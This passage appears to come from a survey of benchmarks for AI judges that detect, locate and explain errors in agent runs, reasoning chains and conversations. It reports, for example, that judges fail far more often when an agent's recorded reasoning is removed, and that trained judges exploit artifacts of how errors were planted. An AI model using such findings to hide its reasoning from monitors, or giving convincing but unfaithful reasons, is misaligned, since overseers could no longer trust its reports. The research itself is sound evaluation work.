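HaluCheck's errors are probably easier to trace than AgentHallu's. Each hallucinated run in HaluCheck has one altered turn, while AgentHallu's natural runs can contain several mistakes and were filtered to remove the easy ones. Many of HaluCheck's altered turns also conflict with something nearby. In one run, a database returns an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports it as 8, so a judge can find the mistake by comparing two neighbouring turns. Some alterations are less obvious, as in a run where an agent looking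 for an actor's films decides to check Australian productions first because the actor is Australian. The original run didn't include that change of plan.

HaluCheck also gives the judge more help by supplying the definitions of the available tools, numbering the turns, and including in the prompt a worked example of a root error and its propagation. In the example, a user asks for a flight from London to Paris, but the assistant searches for London to Berlin and then presents the result as a Paris flight. The example marks the search as the root and the final message as propagation.

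The tool definitions may explain why the hardest errors differ between the two benchmarks. In HaluCheck, judges traced tool-call errors about as well as misread tool results (51.4% and 51.6%), and did worst on planning errors (45.5%). HaluCheck's tool errors are mostly invented tools or wrong inputs, which a judge can check against the definitions. AgentHallu also includes missing and unnecessary calls, which a judge can't identify from the definitions alone.

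Those percentages are lower than the scores in the table above, probably because the breakdown counts unflagged runs as failures, as AgentHallu does. The main results average about 63% across the same 14 models and two languages. The judges flagged roughly 80% of the hallucinated runs, so counting the rest as failures would lower that average to about 50%. In the same breakdown, judges found the root turn more often when the planted error was obvious (56.0%) than when it was moderate (47.2%) or subtle (45.4%).

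Counting only flagged runs can also produce odd rankings. On the Chinese runs, Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest root-turn accuracy, at 68.07%, but its verdicts were right only 46.05% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most accurate verdicts, at 64.55%, but its root-turn accuracy was only 54.93%. Several other models scored almost exactly 50% on the verdicts, the same as a judge that gave every run the same answer.

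### Clues left by planted errors

A planted error may also be easy to find because something other than the mistake reveals the altered step. Xu and Gao (2026) tested for this in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. They examined three benchmarks built for purposes similar to HaluCheck's, including Who&When Pro, but not HaluCheck itself.

Finding a real error often requires comparing steps. In one run of a text-based game, the agent declares a book ready to be put away, and only an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. Yet a simple classifier that reads the words of one step at a time, and never compares steps, picked the step that had been altered to insert an error in all 311 runs by the game-playing agent and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another agent system. The classifier's most heavily weighted words included "already", "so" and "now", so the inserted errors evidently had a recognizable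 style.

The game runs had an even simpler clue. The agent's written reasoning stopped right after the altered step because of how the benchmark's makers inserted the error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what it said, identified the altered step in 99.7% of the runs.

Judges that had no training on these runs seemed to use neither clue. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the altered steps, Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2% and o3 found 56.3%, all far below the classifier. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the altered step, GPT-4.1's score fell by 4.2 points and Claude's by 9.0. Rewording the altered step barely changed either model's score. But removing all of the agent's reasoning lowered the judges' scores by 42 to 46 points, so an agent that doesn't record its reasoning could be much harder to diagnose.

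Fine-tuned judges behaved differently. After training on the game runs, small Qwen models found at least 99.7% of the altered steps, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the extra reasoning removed the clue. A trained judge may therefore score highly only because it has learned how the benchmark's makers insert errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves Who&When Pro's single-agent runs out of its tests because performance on them is "nearly saturated". Clues like these might partly explain that high performance.

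Planted errors aren't always easier for untrained judges to locate than natural ones. On AFTraj, another benchmark in Xu and Gao's audit, with 108 planted and 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro located 63.9% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones, and the word classifier located 65.7% and 20.0%. These gaps don't isolate the effect of planting because the kinds of task also differ. All the coding failures are planted, and most of the natural failures come from other agent tasks.

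None of the HaluCheck judges in the table above was trained on HaluCheck's data, so the clues that Xu and Gao found probably don't explain the judges' high scores. The simpler tasks and the count of flagged runs are more likely reasons. AgentHallu and CatchBench better predict how well a judge will trace an agent's own mistakes.

### Errors that return later in a conversation

In an ordinary conversation, a natural substitute for the root step is the first turn that contains the error, which is turn 1 in the original library conversation. The definition of a root step doesn't carry over directly because each turn may answer a different question and there is no final answer that a correction could fix.

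In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how hallucination rates change over a conversation. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so the tested model answered three times per conversation. Outside programming, it also had to cite sources for its claims.

The judge extracts individual claims from each answer and searches the web for the cited sources, reading full documents where it can. It then checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. It agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the reference supported the claim. For programming, the judge gives one verdict on the whole answer, because a function that looks invented may have been defined elsewhere in the code.

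In the three areas with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since the input for each answer includes the whole conversation. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. This is direct evidence that errors recur, but it covers only wrong references and would miss a false claim that was reworded. It also doesn't show what share of the later errors came from earlier ones. Follow-up questions may ask for finer detail, which would raise the hallucination rate even if the model never repeated an error.

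Programming conversations, by contrast, had fewer hallucinations in later turns. They tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent code.

HalluHard's labels show which claims in each turn are wrong, but not which of those errors came from an earlier turn. If the library's assistant cited a nonexistent local history in turn 1 and again in turn 3, the judge could mark both claims as hallucinated without connecting them. Fan and colleagues found repeated references by comparing turns afterwards. They also mention DiaHalu, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether models can detect hallucinations in human-annotated conversations.

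HaluCheck and AFTraj both require a judge to name the turn where an error began, but they use records of agents at work. There appears to be no comparable test for ordinary chat. The method described earlier for repairing misunderstood travel requests comes close, because it estimates which past interpretation caused the problem. But it tracks what the assistant thinks the user wants, and finding a false date that the assistant introduced itself would be a different task.

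## Locating the first mistake in a chain of reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning in steps before they answer. In one case, a model had to put the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. By step 3 it had correctly placed "credulity" first, "hypochlorite" second and the two words beginning with "p" last. In step 4 it worked out that "phone" comes before "ponderosa", but gave the full order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa", leaving out "hypochlorite". It restored the word in step 5, so the final answer was right despite the mistake in step 4.

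A judge needs only the text and the alphabet to find this mistake, so missing facts can't explain a failure. By contrast, a judge that misses a false opening date for a library may simply not know the date. Reasoning errors therefore test the ability to locate a mistake with much less interference from gaps in knowledge.

Reasoning mistakes also differ from hallucinated facts, such as a false date, which are wrong wherever they appear. A reasoning step is wrong because it doesn't follow from the question and the earlier steps. For example, "The library was 45 years old" follows from 1913 and 1958, but not from 1931 and 1958. This makes a bad step similar to a faithfulness error, and AgentHallu counts such steps as hallucinations. But a judge that is good at checking arithmetic may still be bad at spotting a false date.

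### Finding a mistake and correcting it

The word-sorting example comes from BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset that Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues introduced in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). Earlier work had found that models often made their answers worse when they tried to correct their own reasoning. Tyen and colleagues tested separately whether models could find a mistake and whether they could correct it once told where it was.

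The dataset has 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing sequences of brackets. For the bracket puzzles, a program labelled most of the mistakes. For the others, at least three people without special expertise looked for the first wrong step in each solution. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.979 (1 is complete agreement), so low scores can't be due to disputed labels.

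GPT-4 did best. It named the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, in 52.9% of cases on average when it judged one step at a time, and in 39.8% when it read the whole solution at once. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14.8% and 10.4%, respectively. Judging each step separately also produced more false alarms, as may have happened in AgentHallu, but these had little effect on the scores because most of the solutions contained a mistake.

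To test correction, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of each mistake. The model kept the steps before it, wrote a different version of the wrong step and continued from there. For comparison, they also had the model restart from a random step. The table shows the percentage of wrong final answers that became right.

| Puzzle | True location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 |
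| Tracking objects | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 |

Giving PaLM 2 the true location clearly helped, but "can correct them" is generous, since most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The model also didn't have to understand the mistake. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that continuing from a correct beginning takes only the ability the model used to write the original solution.

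Restarting can also make a right answer wrong. This happened to as many as 11% of the right answers when the model was given the mistake's true location. Tyen and colleagues simulated less reliable locations and found that, for most of the puzzles, the gains exceeded the losses once about 60 to 70% of the locations were right. GPT-4's average accuracy at locating mistakes was below that range.

### Newer models on similar tests

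*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reused the bracket puzzles. GPT-4o found the first mistake in 8.0% of cases, compared with 56.0% for DeepSeek R1 and 55.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Random guessing scored 1.4%. GPT-4 had scored 44.3% on brackets in 2023, but it judged one step at a time, so the results aren't directly comparable.

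Scores are higher on school arithmetic. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 400 word-problem solutions in which people had marked the first error. DeepSeek-V3.2 identified the right step in 80.7% of the flawed solutions. On medical reasoning with planted errors, it identified the right step in 44.9% and also rejected two-thirds of the sound solutions. Medical reasoning requires outside knowledge, so weak reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop.

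Olympiad mathematics is a harder test. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The paper scores judges by balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the percentage of sound solutions that the judge passes and the percentage of flawed ones in which it identifies the first wrong step. GPT-5 scored highest, at 70.6. Llama 3.3 70B scored 49.4, slightly below the 50 that a judge would get by passing every solution.

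### Comparing the work with a correct solution

A judge might miss a mistake because it can't solve the problem itself. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this by giving models a correct reference solution. They used 1,002 flawed solutions to school word problems from the VtG dataset and 2,077 flawed solutions to harder problems from PRM800K. They refer to both sets as student solutions, although a language model wrote the ones in PRM800K.

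A reference solution may use a different method from the student's. In one problem about kitchens on a space station, the student took six steps and introduced an unknown x, while the reference took three steps without one. The two solutions shared no intermediate result until the student's fourth step. So the researchers also had each model rewrite the reference to follow the student's method, changing only what was needed to correct the student's work. The model then used this version to look for the error. The table gives the percentage of first errors that each model located.

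| Judge | VtG: no solution | VtG: reference | VtG: corrected version | PRM800K: no solution | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
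| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Random guess | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The reference helped most of the models, but they still missed more than a third of the errors in VtG and at least half of those in PRM800K. They had the right answer and a valid way to reach it, so inability to solve the problem can't fully explain the failures. The corrected version helped most with models that were still far behind when given only the reference, adding nearly 12 points for Llama 3 70B on VtG.

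Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve problems, got worse because its corrected versions of the students' solutions were often wrong. In one, it left the student's mistake in place and made further false deductions to reach the reference answer, even though it could solve the same problem correctly by itself.

For any given model, solving a problem correctly was only weakly related to locating the student's error in it. Pandit and colleagues compared different models and found that those better at solving difficult mathematics tended to be better judges. These findings are compatible because a strong model may be better at both tasks overall and still miss an error in a problem it can solve.

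*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports a similar inconsistency on abstract logic problems that require no subject knowledge. Models often wrote proofs containing a faulty inference that they rejected when they saw it in isolation.

### Why judges choose a later step

Srivatsa and colleagues found that when a student had misunderstood the question, models tended to place the error much later than it occurred, perhaps because such a mistake can look reasonable until its consequences appear. Models showed no such tendency with calculation errors, probably because the wrong sum is visible in the step itself. When a solution left out a quantity or added an unnecessary one, models tended to choose a step slightly too early.

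Samanta and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen 2.5 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. It chose an unsuitable method in step 3 and applied it in step 4. After feedback that its answer was wrong, the model identified step 4 as the mistake and restarted from there, which kept the unsuitable method and led to another wrong answer. On its next attempt, it identified step 3 as the mistake, changed the method and got the correct distance, 7.

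Across the experiments, restarting at or before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting after it. The restart point may not account for all of that difference, because errors in difficult problems are probably harder both to locate and to correct.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called PRO, which checks each step against the next one as well as those before it. It then tries rewriting the suspect steps to see which repair removes the inconsistency. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B located 76.8% of first errors with PRO, up from 65.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 located no more errors than before, but it accepted 95.3% of the sound solutions, up from 79.3%.

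### Step numbers and quotations

Samanta and colleagues also tested whether the form of the answer matters. Eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters solved problems in mathematics, science and common sense, writing one step per paragraph. When a final answer was wrong, the model had to locate the first error in its own solution. In one version, the steps were numbered and the model gave the number of the first wrong one, while in the other, the solution was continuous text and the model quoted the exact words where the error began.

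Only 0.8% of the attempts to give a step number failed, compared with 26.9% of the attempts to quote. An attempt failed if the program couldn't use the answer, either because it contained no valid step number or because the quoted words weren't in the solution. These rates therefore don't measure how often the model chose the wrong place. A model could find the error but fail because it changed one symbol while copying a formula, or succeed by guessing a step number.

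The table gives results for five of the models. The "too late" columns include only solutions where the model gave a usable answer in both forms.

| Model | Unusable numbers | Unusable quotations | Too late, numbers | Too late, quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 19% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 5% | 33% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 11% | 31% | 39% |
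| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 21% | 8% | 15% |

Models often placed the error too late, even though both prompts warned that a mistake can look fine for several steps. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, 25% of step numbers were too late, compared with 30% of quotations. Numbering the steps therefore seems to help these models locate the error slightly better, as well as preventing copying failures.

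Most of the overall difference still came from unusable answers. Of all the attempts, 65.5% of the step numbers and 47.5% of the quotations pointed to the first error or somewhere before it. Without the unusable answers, the figures are about 66% and 65%. (A model that always named step 1 would score 100% on this measure, so it doesn't show how precise the locations were.)

The locations this study treats as correct are uncertain because three Claude models chose them. The researchers used the step that at least two models chose, or the middle of the three steps if all three differed. All three agreed in 68% of cases, but models from one company may make the same mistakes. These labels are better suited to comparing the two answer forms than to measuring how often a model is right. They don't affect the count of unusable answers.

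The answer format can matter even without quotations. Pandit and colleagues asked models either for the number of the first wrong step or for a verdict on every step, taking the first one marked wrong as the answer. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy from 52.5 to 66.1 and GPT-5's from 70.6 to 76.7, while o4-mini stayed at about 67. This narrowed Gemini's gap to o4-mini from about 15 points to about one. The researchers suspect that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, so the format may affect how the judge looks for mistakes as well as how it reports them.

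Weaker judges didn't always benefit. Qwen2.5-72B's balanced accuracy rose from 26.5 to 48.1, but the harmonic mean of the same two percentages, which is low when either one is low, fell from 16.4 to 10.7. Pandit and colleagues recommend trying both formats with each judge. A developer who needs the exact wrong words could also ask for a step number and then a quotation, so that a copying error doesn't lose the location. Benchmarks that require quotations should report unusable answers separately from wrong locations, since better instructions or more forgiving text matching may reduce unusable answers without making the judge better at finding mistakes.

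## Whether the judge's stated reason is correct

A judge can mark the right words for the wrong reason, as the judge in the library example did when it mistook 1958 for the opening year. A score based only on location can't reveal this mistake, so some researchers also grade the judge's reason.

Evaluations of a judge's stated reason don't all measure the same thing. A reason is coherent if it makes sense and supports the verdict, and correct if it names the real error. One can also ask whether the reason reflects how the judge reached its verdict, or whether the judge reached it some other way and then wrote a plausible justification.

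### A coherent reason that names the wrong defect

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could judge programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids. They took 32 working programs and made a faulty copy of each by introducing small changes. The copies still ran but produced physically wrong results. One copy, a solver for Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid flow), had a reversed sign in the line that calculates how the velocity changes over time.

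Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its thinking turned off, ran this program and correctly judged it invalid. The results became "NaN" ("not a number") values after a few time steps, which the judge attributed to a mistake in calculating the speed of a shock wave. The working program calculated the shock speed in exactly the same way, so that was not the error, although a wrong shock speed could ruin such a simulation. The judge's explanation left out the reversed sign, which was the actual error. A programmer who trusted this explanation would rewrite a correct line and leave the faulty one in place.

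### One rating for location and reason together

Luo and colleagues built HalluDial in 2024, when most benchmarks tested only detection. It has 146,856 responses from conversations about topics such as music, food and animals. Five language models wrote 91,785 of them in the ordinary way, and GPT-4 wrote another 36,714 with deliberate hallucinations. The rest came from an existing dataset of reliable responses. GPT-4 also located the hallucinations and explained why they were wrong. In one conversation, the assistant calls the Chicago area's economy small, with around a million employees. GPT-4 identified the understatement and cited the source's figure of more than four million.

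The researchers trained their own judge, HalluJudge, on 60% of the data, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Raters then assessed the locations and reasons given by HalluJudge and two other models. The table also shows detection scores (macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and clean responses) and two measures of how closely a judge's wording resembled the gold label.

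| Judge | Detection | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 47.92 | 45.26 | 63.60 | not rated |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.15 | 14.80 | 44.66 | not rated |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.88 | 52.58 | 69.49 | 83.41 |
| GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 76.39 | 72.38 | 83.09 | 89.41 |
| HalluJudge | 84.92 | 77.38 | 86.38 | 93.65 |

The raters' scores suggest that GPT-4 explained almost nine in ten hallucinations properly and that a much smaller model could learn to do even better, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Although the paper calls them human ratings, one of the three raters was GPT-4o. It had to give a single label, "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", for the verdict, the location and the reason together. If the two people used the same labels, as seems likely, the scores don't show whether a rejected judgment had the wrong location or the wrong reason. A lenient rater could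 also have accepted a judgment that marked the right words but misread the source.

Missed hallucinations don't lower these scores either, because the raters saw only cases that the judges had flagged. This probably makes HalluJudge look better than it is. Its verdicts were right 98.3% of the time in the part of the test with deliberately written errors, but its macro-F1 on ordinary responses was only 58.6, compared with 69.3 for GPT-4. HalluJudge therefore probably flagged mostly errors that GPT-4 had written on purpose, and it had learned from GPT-4's explanations of such errors.

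Another problem is that the raters assessed the same version of GPT-4 that labelled the data. This may not have affected their scores much, since GPT-4o's instructions didn't include the gold label. But the other two measures compare each judge's wording with GPT-4's, which favours GPT-4 and HalluJudge, a model trained to write like it.

Vicuna-7B scores three times as high as Llama 2 70B on ROUGE-L, although Llama 2 70B detects hallucinations better by macro-F1. About 60% of HalluDial's responses contain no hallucination, and the correct judgment for those is just "No". Vicuna rarely flagged anything, so it probably matched many of those labels exactly without having to explain an error.

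Word overlap is a poor measure of correctness even for real explanations. ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order. Suppose the gold reason is "The fact sheet gives 1931 as the year the library opened." The mistaken reason "The fact sheet gives 1958 as the year the library opened" shares ten of its eleven words with the gold reason and scores 0.91. The correct reason "It opened in 1931, not 1913" scores only 0.12.

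### Explaining an agent's error

For AgentHallu, Liu and colleagues checked how well several automatic ways of grading explanations agreed with people. Three people rated 100 explanations by five models on a five-point scale, and the researchers calculated rank correlations between these ratings and the automatic grades. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same.

| Grader | Correlation with people |
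|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 |

GPT-5 was also one of the judges, so it graded some of its own explanations. Its average grade for them differed from the human average by only 0.15 points, similar to the difference for other models, and it graded Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations more strictly than people did. This supports using GPT-5 to grade explanations, though the five models ranged from strong to very weak, which makes a high correlation with human grades easier to reach.

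In the main test, GPT-5 compared each judge's explanation with one approved by the human annotators and gave it a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | What the explanation does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cites irrelevant details and invented evidence |
| 2 | Names a real error, but at a later step than the root |
| 3 | Refers to the right step, but gives the wrong cause |
| 4 | Gives the main cause, with something missing or imprecise |
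| 5 | Gives exactly the right cause and adds nothing unsupported |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, at 2.4, and had also found the most root steps (41.1%). Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.1, and GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each averaged 2.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained reasoning errors much better than tool-use errors (3.2 versus 1.3).

The averages probably include runs for which the judge gave no explanation. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.2, which is below the lowest score an explanation can get, so a hallucinated run that a judge passed as clean apparently counts as zero. Those zeros would lower the averages, so the best judge's 2.4 may not mean that it rarely understood the error.

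If so, the published figures allow a rough estimate of how good Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations were when it found the right step. Its detection scores imply that it flagged about 81% of the hallucinated runs. It therefore named the right step in 41% of them and a wrong step in about 40%. An explanation of a wrong step should score 1 or 2, which gives two limits for the average score at the right step:

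(2.4 − 0.40 × 2) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 3.9

(2.4 − 0.40 × 1) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 4.9

The same estimate for GPT-5 is at least 4.2. These judges therefore seem to have had more trouble finding the step than explaining it. Once they found it, they usually gave at least roughly the right cause.

The scale also penalizes a good reason attached to the wrong step. In the run with the misidentified penguin, DeepSeek-V3.1 explained that the agent had accepted the user's claim without checking it. This is nearly the same as the human explanation, but DeepSeek picked a step that was too late, so its explanation would score only a 2. A single explanation score, such as HalluTruthQA's best of 0.644, is hard to interpret without knowing which failures can lower it.

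### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the judge's reason separately from its verdict. Each of its 2,092 questions, in areas such as medicine, law and science, had a correct answer and an answer with a planted error. The error was an invented fact, reversed logic, a claim stripped of its qualifications or a missing condition. The judge read both answers, wrote a short reason and then chose the better answer.

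When a judge had chosen correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether the judge's reason identified the planted error. A reason failed if it only said in general terms that one answer was more accurate, or if it named a different error. Claude checked 100 reasons from each of seven judges, and 622 of the 700 (89%) passed.

A person then reviewed all 78 reasons that had failed and accepted 10 of them, which would raise the figure to about 90%. The reviewer also agreed with Claude about 42 reasons that had passed, but could see Claude's decisions, which may have encouraged agreement. Six of the ten disagreements involved a missing condition. Judging whether a reason has identified an omission is evidently harder than judging whether it has identified a false statement.

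When the judges in this study reached the right verdict, they usually gave the right reason, but the task made this easier because they could find the error by comparing the faulty answer with a correct one. A judge checking a single text can't do that. The errors GPT-4o planted may also have been fairly obvious. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the errors for a sample of the same questions, the judges' accuracy on invented facts fell by 22 to 40 percentage points.

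On questions that at least one judge got wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a correct reason for 44% of its correct verdicts, the lowest share of any judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, at 92%. Each percentage is probably based on about a dozen reasons or fewer. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, so the figures are too imprecise to rank the judges.

Checking the reasons only for right verdicts can also make a weak judge look good. On these harder questions, 75% of GPT-4o-mini's right verdicts had a right reason, not far below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 86%. But GPT-4o-mini seldom reached the right verdict. Li and colleagues estimate that it gave both a right verdict and a right reason for 20% of the questions, compared with 77% for Claude.

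Berman and colleagues found a much larger gap between verdicts and reasons in their simulation programs. Each of the 32 faulty programs appeared in four versions with different comments and variable names, for a total of 128. The judge read a program, gave a verdict, and could then take up to six actions, such as running the code, before its final answer. Whenever a judge correctly called a faulty program invalid, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the judge's reason with the working and faulty code.

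| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | Gemini 3.7 Flash, high thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs judged invalid | 120 of 128 | 124 of 128 |
| Reasons that missed every real defect | 31% | 0% |
| Reasons with a false claim about the code | 21% | 3.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right verdict on 94% of faulty programs, and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 97%. If a right answer must also name at least one real defect, Gemini 3.7 Flash stays at 97% but Gemini 2.5 Flash falls to about 65%, so testing verdicts alone would have missed most of the difference between them.

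A judge can also get many "invalid" verdicts right just by tending to reject what it is given. With thinking turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 25% of the working programs with misleading comments.

Many of the wrong reasons began with a correct observation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a program, it often detected the effects of a reversed sign but attributed them to another part of the code. Running the code still improved the verdicts overall.

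A human expert graded 20 of the reasons without seeing Gemini 3.1 Pro's grades. The two agreed in 19 cases on whether the reason named a real defect, and in 18 on whether it made a false claim. In both disagreements about false claims, the expert accepted a claim by Gemini 2.5 Flash that Gemini 3.1 Pro had marked as false, so the 21% figure may be slightly too high.

### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

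Gemini 3.7 Flash once accepted a faulty wave simulation after what looked like a careful numerical check. Its stated reason was that the program's output matched the expected values within a small tolerance. But the check didn't test for the program's error, an extra force that violated conservation laws.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how often reasons for wrong verdicts are coherent. People compared 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. They picked the better answer or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason each time. Twelve language models then made the same comparisons.

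To test whether the models' reasons matched their verdicts, the researchers showed readers 390 model-written reasons in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the answers, and asked which answer each reason favoured. When a judge's verdict differed from the human preference, readers could identify the judge's verdict from 87% of its reasons. Only 2% pointed to the human choice.

The 2% is low almost by definition, since a reason that supports one verdict can't also support a different one. The 87% is more informative because it means most wrong verdicts came with a reason that clearly supported them. A reviewer who checks only whether the reason fits the verdict will therefore catch few mistakes.

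The researchers also automated the test with a model trained to detect whether one statement follows from another. They left out Yoruba, where this model was unreliable even on reasons given by humans. The table gives results for four of the judges. The last column shows how fully a judge's reason covered the points in the human one, from 0 to 100.

| Judge | Reason fits the judge's verdict | Reason fits the human preference | Coverage of the human reason |
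|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.9% | 58.3% | 36.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 54.2% | 30.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.9% | 55.7% | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 42.3% | 25.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons fit its verdicts best, but Claude Sonnet 4's covered more of what people had written. The automated test probably underestimates how often the reasons fit the verdicts. For the wrong verdicts in the human sample, the test identified the judge's choice from 70% of the reasons, while readers identified it from 87%.

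Coverage helps separate right verdicts from wrong ones. It averaged 36 to 39 when the judge agreed with people and 21 to 23 when it didn't. Mikhailov and colleagues didn't check this measure against human ratings. It also requires a person's stated reason for comparison, which is rarely available outside a benchmark.

PRIMEAPE also uses "wrong" more loosely than a test of planted errors does. A verdict is wrong if it differs from one annotator's choice, which someone else reviewed. People called 72% of the truthfulness comparisons a tie, and judges chose ties less often, so some of the coherent reasons for "wrong" verdicts may defend a reasonable preference. PRIMEAPE is good evidence that coherence doesn't guarantee agreement with people, but it doesn't measure how often judges misdescribe a factual error.

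Asking a model to check its own reason may not help much. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models write answers and reasons that met set requirements and then judge what they had written. One test required a correct answer with a deliberately flawed reason. The models averaged 0.58 on this test, and GPT-5 scored −0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement between the writing and the judging. A low score could mean that the model failed to write a flawed reason or failed to recognize one.

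In a set of medical cases, the models that gave more self-consistent answers also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified, so high consistency isn't a sign of safety.

### Does the reason show how the judge decided?

A judge's stated reason can correctly identify the error even if it didn't influence the verdict. This may not matter to an editor, who can check the error against the source. A developer who wants to predict when the judge will fail has more need to know what did influence the verdict.

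None of these studies directly tests whether the judge's stated reason is what led to its verdict. They compare the reason with the known error, a human explanation or the verdict itself, and a close match with any of these doesn't show how the judge decided.

The order of a judge's answer is limited evidence of whether its stated reason influenced its verdict. In HalluDial and AgentHallu, the judge gives its verdict first, so the written reason can't have influenced it, though the reason may summarize thinking that the model did beforehand. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* and PRIMEAPE, the judge gives its reason first, so the reason could influence the verdict.

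Mikhailov and colleagues found signs that writing a reason sometimes changes a judge's verdict, and not always for the better. They ran the same judges with and without a request for reasons. When a judge assessed all five qualities at once, asking for reasons raised average macro-F1 by 1.4 points, mainly because three weak judges improved. When it assessed each quality separately, asking for reasons lowered the average by 1.5 points and the score for truthfulness by 4.6. Even a reason that affects the verdict can leave out other influences on it.

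The order of the two answers can influence which one a judge chooses. When the researchers swapped the answers, the judges chose the same position both times in about 19% of comparisons, usually the first. In these cases, a reason based only on the chosen answer's quality would be incomplete. The judges gave no reasons in that experiment, so it can't show whether they would have mentioned the order.

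The simulation programs could provide a more direct test. Several open models changed how often they judged programs valid when Berman and colleagues removed or altered the comments or replaced the variable names, none of which affects what a program computes. Researchers could look for programs whose verdict changed when only the comments did, then read the two reasons. If the judge cited an error in the equations without mentioning the comments, its reason would have left out something that changed its verdict.

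## How detection and localization come apart

GPT-5 correctly judged whether an agent's answer was hallucinated in 70.6% of AgentHallu's 693 runs, but it found the responsible step in only 32.7% of the 443 hallucinated runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at locating errors than at detecting them. However, the detection score also covers 250 clean runs, and the two scores differ in how easily a judge could reach them by guessing.

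### Detected first, then located

A judge in AgentHallu names a step only if it has called the run hallucinated. The share of errors it locates is therefore the product of two other shares:

errors located ÷ all errors = (errors detected ÷ all errors) × (errors located ÷ errors detected)

Liu and colleagues publish only the share on the left, but the other two follow from their detection scores. They report accuracy over all runs, and also the average of two shares: hallucinated runs flagged (f) and clean runs passed (c). For GPT-5 this gives two equations:

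(f + c) ÷ 2 = 73.2

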